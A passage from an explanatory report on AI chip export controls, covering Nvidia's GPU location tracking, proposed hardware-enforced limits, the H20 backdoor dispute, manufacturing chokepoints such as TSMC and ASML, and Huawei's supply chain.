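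The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Nvidia's behaviour supports Foster. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs and could show which country they are in (Newsroom America, 2026, *Media Monitor*). Customers could at first choose whether to install it, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out GPUs, known as "neoclouds" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more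 than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and response times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The requirement could affect Cudo Compute, a British partner of Public AI, if Nvidia counts it as a neocloud. A competitor that rents out only AMD chips would not have to install anything. A voluntary scheme run by one chipmaker therefore loses coverage whenever customers buy from another, unlike a law that covers every American chip above a certain performance.

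### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want chips to prevent forbidden uses as well as report where they are. Sastry and colleagues describe several designs, none of which is ready for general use:

- A chip could exchange data quickly with only a small number of others. A customer could use the group to run a model but would find it too slow for training a very large one.
- A chip could need a fresh digital permit from time to time, and slow down or stop without one.
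- A large training run could require digital keys from several organisations, so that no company could start one alone.

Unlike licences, these designs could stop a chip that has already changed hands. But they are much harder to build, because the chip has to resist an owner with plenty of time and good tools. Researchers have already extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. A limit on connections can't detect a harmful request, and it wouldn't restrict a dangerous model that fits on one server.

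Hardware diversity weakens these controls more than it weakens any others. Nvidia's engineers can't add a permit system to SambaNova's processor, so each maker would have to design, test and repair its own. If one maker made a mistake, anyone who wanted to avoid the rules could buy its chips.

### The H20 dispute

A public service has good reason to avoid a chip that somebody else can turn off. Suppose the GPUs that run the 70B Apertus needed a new permit every 30 days. If the permit server failed, or a government ordered a block on permits for Switzerland, the chat page would go down within a month, even though the weights, which no supplier was supposed to be able to take back, would be untouched.

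China raised this objection in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China, then reversed the decision after Huang lobbied the president (Phenomenal World, 2025). About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to control or spy on it. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down.

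Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post on 5 August called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers would eventually find any built-in switch. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s that deliberately gave officials a way in, and in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber did not object to software that lets owners find or disable their own equipment, such as a feature for locating a lost phone.

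The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and it had another motive, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the worry remains even if the H20 had no backdoor, because a customer can't inspect a finished chip thoroughly enough to rule one out, and the shutdown of Fable 5 showed that the US government will use an American company to cut off foreign users at a few hours' notice.

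Supporters of hardware controls reply that a mechanism can be narrow and open to inspection. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for CNAS, that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. A later proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure processor in a sealed case with the accelerator. Outsiders could examine the processor's design, and changing its rules would require several parties, possibly including rival governments, to agree.

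A location check can be narrower still. The March text of the Chip Security Act calls for a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, which a maker could provide without the power to switch the chip off. Fleet Intelligence also fits what Nvidia promised in 2025, since it reports on chips rather than disabling them. Nvidia could still refuse to supply a customer whose chips stopped reporting, but chips already installed would keep running. A public body could accept this more easily than a permit system. In its contract, it could ask for access to the tracking software's source code, a list of everything the software sends, and a written promise that nobody can use it to stop a chip.

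### One chipmaker or five

More chipmakers might make control harder. In a hypothetical market where one maker supplies 85 percent of accelerators, a government needs only one agreement to cover that share. If five makers supply 20 percent each, it needs four agreements to cover 80 percent. The remaining maker would also attract the customers who most want to avoid the rules, so its chips could matter more than those of any other maker with the same share.

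Agreements with chipmakers are not the only kind. Most chip companies only design their products and pay another company to manufacture them, so the result also depends on how many of them share a factory:

| Hypothetical market | Agreements with designers | Agreements with manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| One designer with 85%, using one manufacturer | 1, covering 85% | 1, covering at least 85% |
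| Five designers with 20% each, all using one manufacturer | 4, covering 80% | 1, covering 100% |
| Five designers with 20% each, one with its own factories | 4, covering 80% | 1, covering 80% |
| Five designers with 20% each, all with their own factories | 4, covering 80% | 4, covering 80% |

The real market is closest to the third row. TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and SambaNova. Of the chips that the Utility and Argonne use, only Intel's processors come from the designer's own factories, and Intel also buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML. Most accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

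Most of these designers are also American, so one US law can bind them all without a separate agreement with each. For this kind of control, the number of countries where companies design chips matters more than the number of brands.

However, controlling manufacturing does less than controlling finished chips. TSMC can refuse an order or report how many chips it made, which a regulator could compare with the designers' sales, but it can't tell where a chip is a year later or what it is being used for. It can also be deceived about who its customers are. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made part in a Huawei Ascend processor, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the part for another Chinese company.

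Manufacturing controls also need more governments to agree, because TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and two of the memory makers are South Korean. Since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to limit China's access to chipmaking machines (American Action Forum, *Beyond Chips*). Faisal reports that the MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, would give partner countries 150 days to align their rules with America's. Beijing called the chip bills a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved them into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

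### Huawei's separate supply chain

Huawei comes closest to escaping these controls. It designs its Ascend chips in China, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times. This takes longer and produces more defective chips. Huawei has also announced its own high-bandwidth memory to replace the foreign memory it can no longer buy freely.

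China's production of AI chips has been small. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate that IST cites implies that Chinese factories would make a total of fewer than 500,000 chips in 2026 that are comparable to the H200. The House Select Committee on China concluded in an April 2026 report that China still can't make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality it needs. The committee wants tighter controls and so has a reason to stress how well they work, but its conclusion fits the other figures.

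Even this supply chain is not fully separate. Chiu (2026) reports in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's own version of the older lithography machines is not ready for production, and that American and allied companies speed up its progress by still servicing equipment in China. The MATCH Act would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines there. If China learns to build and repair its own machines, the United States will lose most of this influence, and foreign buyers of Ascend chips will instead have to consider what the Chinese government might demand of Huawei.

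### What chip controls can do about published models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The weights are no longer a chokepoint, and computing power is a better candidate. Many Western companies run Alibaba's Qwen models on American chips (AI Frontiers, *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*), so a model from China can still depend on hardware that the United States controls.

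How useful hardware controls are depends on the size of the model and how heavily it is used. The 70B Apertus, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes about 35 gigabytes and can run on an expensive desktop computer, which no export office will notice. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs a large server. Suppose a criminal group wants to run 10,000 copies of an AI agent at once, and a server with eight accelerators can handle 100 of them. The group would need 800 accelerators and would probably have to rent them from a company that could ask questions. A careful attacker running a single agent would need only part of one server.

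Chip controls can therefore limit large-scale misuse of a published model and make it harder to train a successor. They can't stop a small group from using a model that is dangerous even when used on a small scale. Sastry and colleagues accept this and see it as a reason to oversee powerful models while developers are still training them.

### One platform and many governments

A single public platform buys too few chips to affect hardware controls. Public AI planned to use 24 GPUs at launch, while Nvidia's location software already covers 100,000. Even Argonne's planned Tara machine would have only 2,688 accelerators, compared with the tens of thousands needed to train a leading model. A platform that chooses AMD to get better terms from its suppliers doesn't need to worry about undermining compute governance.

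A public platform's software could have more influence than its purchases. If its engineers write fast kernels for another maker's chip and publish them, every other user of that chip benefits, including users they would not have chosen to help. Most of this work helps ordinary customers, and public bodies have good reasons to do it. Kernels for Ascend raise a harder question than kernels for AMD, because they make it easier to do without chips that American and allied governments can control.

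Many governments acting together could change the market. If 30 of them each moved an order for 20,000 accelerators away from Nvidia, the total of 600,000 would exceed the number of H200-class chips expected from all of China's factories in 2026. If the orders went to AMD, the chips would be subject to the same American laws and made in the same Taiwanese factories. If they went to new European or Indian designs made by TSMC, manufacturing controls would still apply, but Washington would need more help from other governments to track the finished chips. Orders for Huawei's chips would weaken American controls most and give Huawei money to expand, although Huawei would struggle to fill the orders while Chinese customers are short of chips.

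Some governments already avoid relying on one country's AI technology. Malaysia is building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology, according to a December 2026 report by Techkoll. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of separation among the risks of compute governance, because strict controls give buyers a reason to look for chips that the controls don't cover. A government that fears the United States could switch off its chips has more reason to buy from Huawei than one that only has to report where its chips are.
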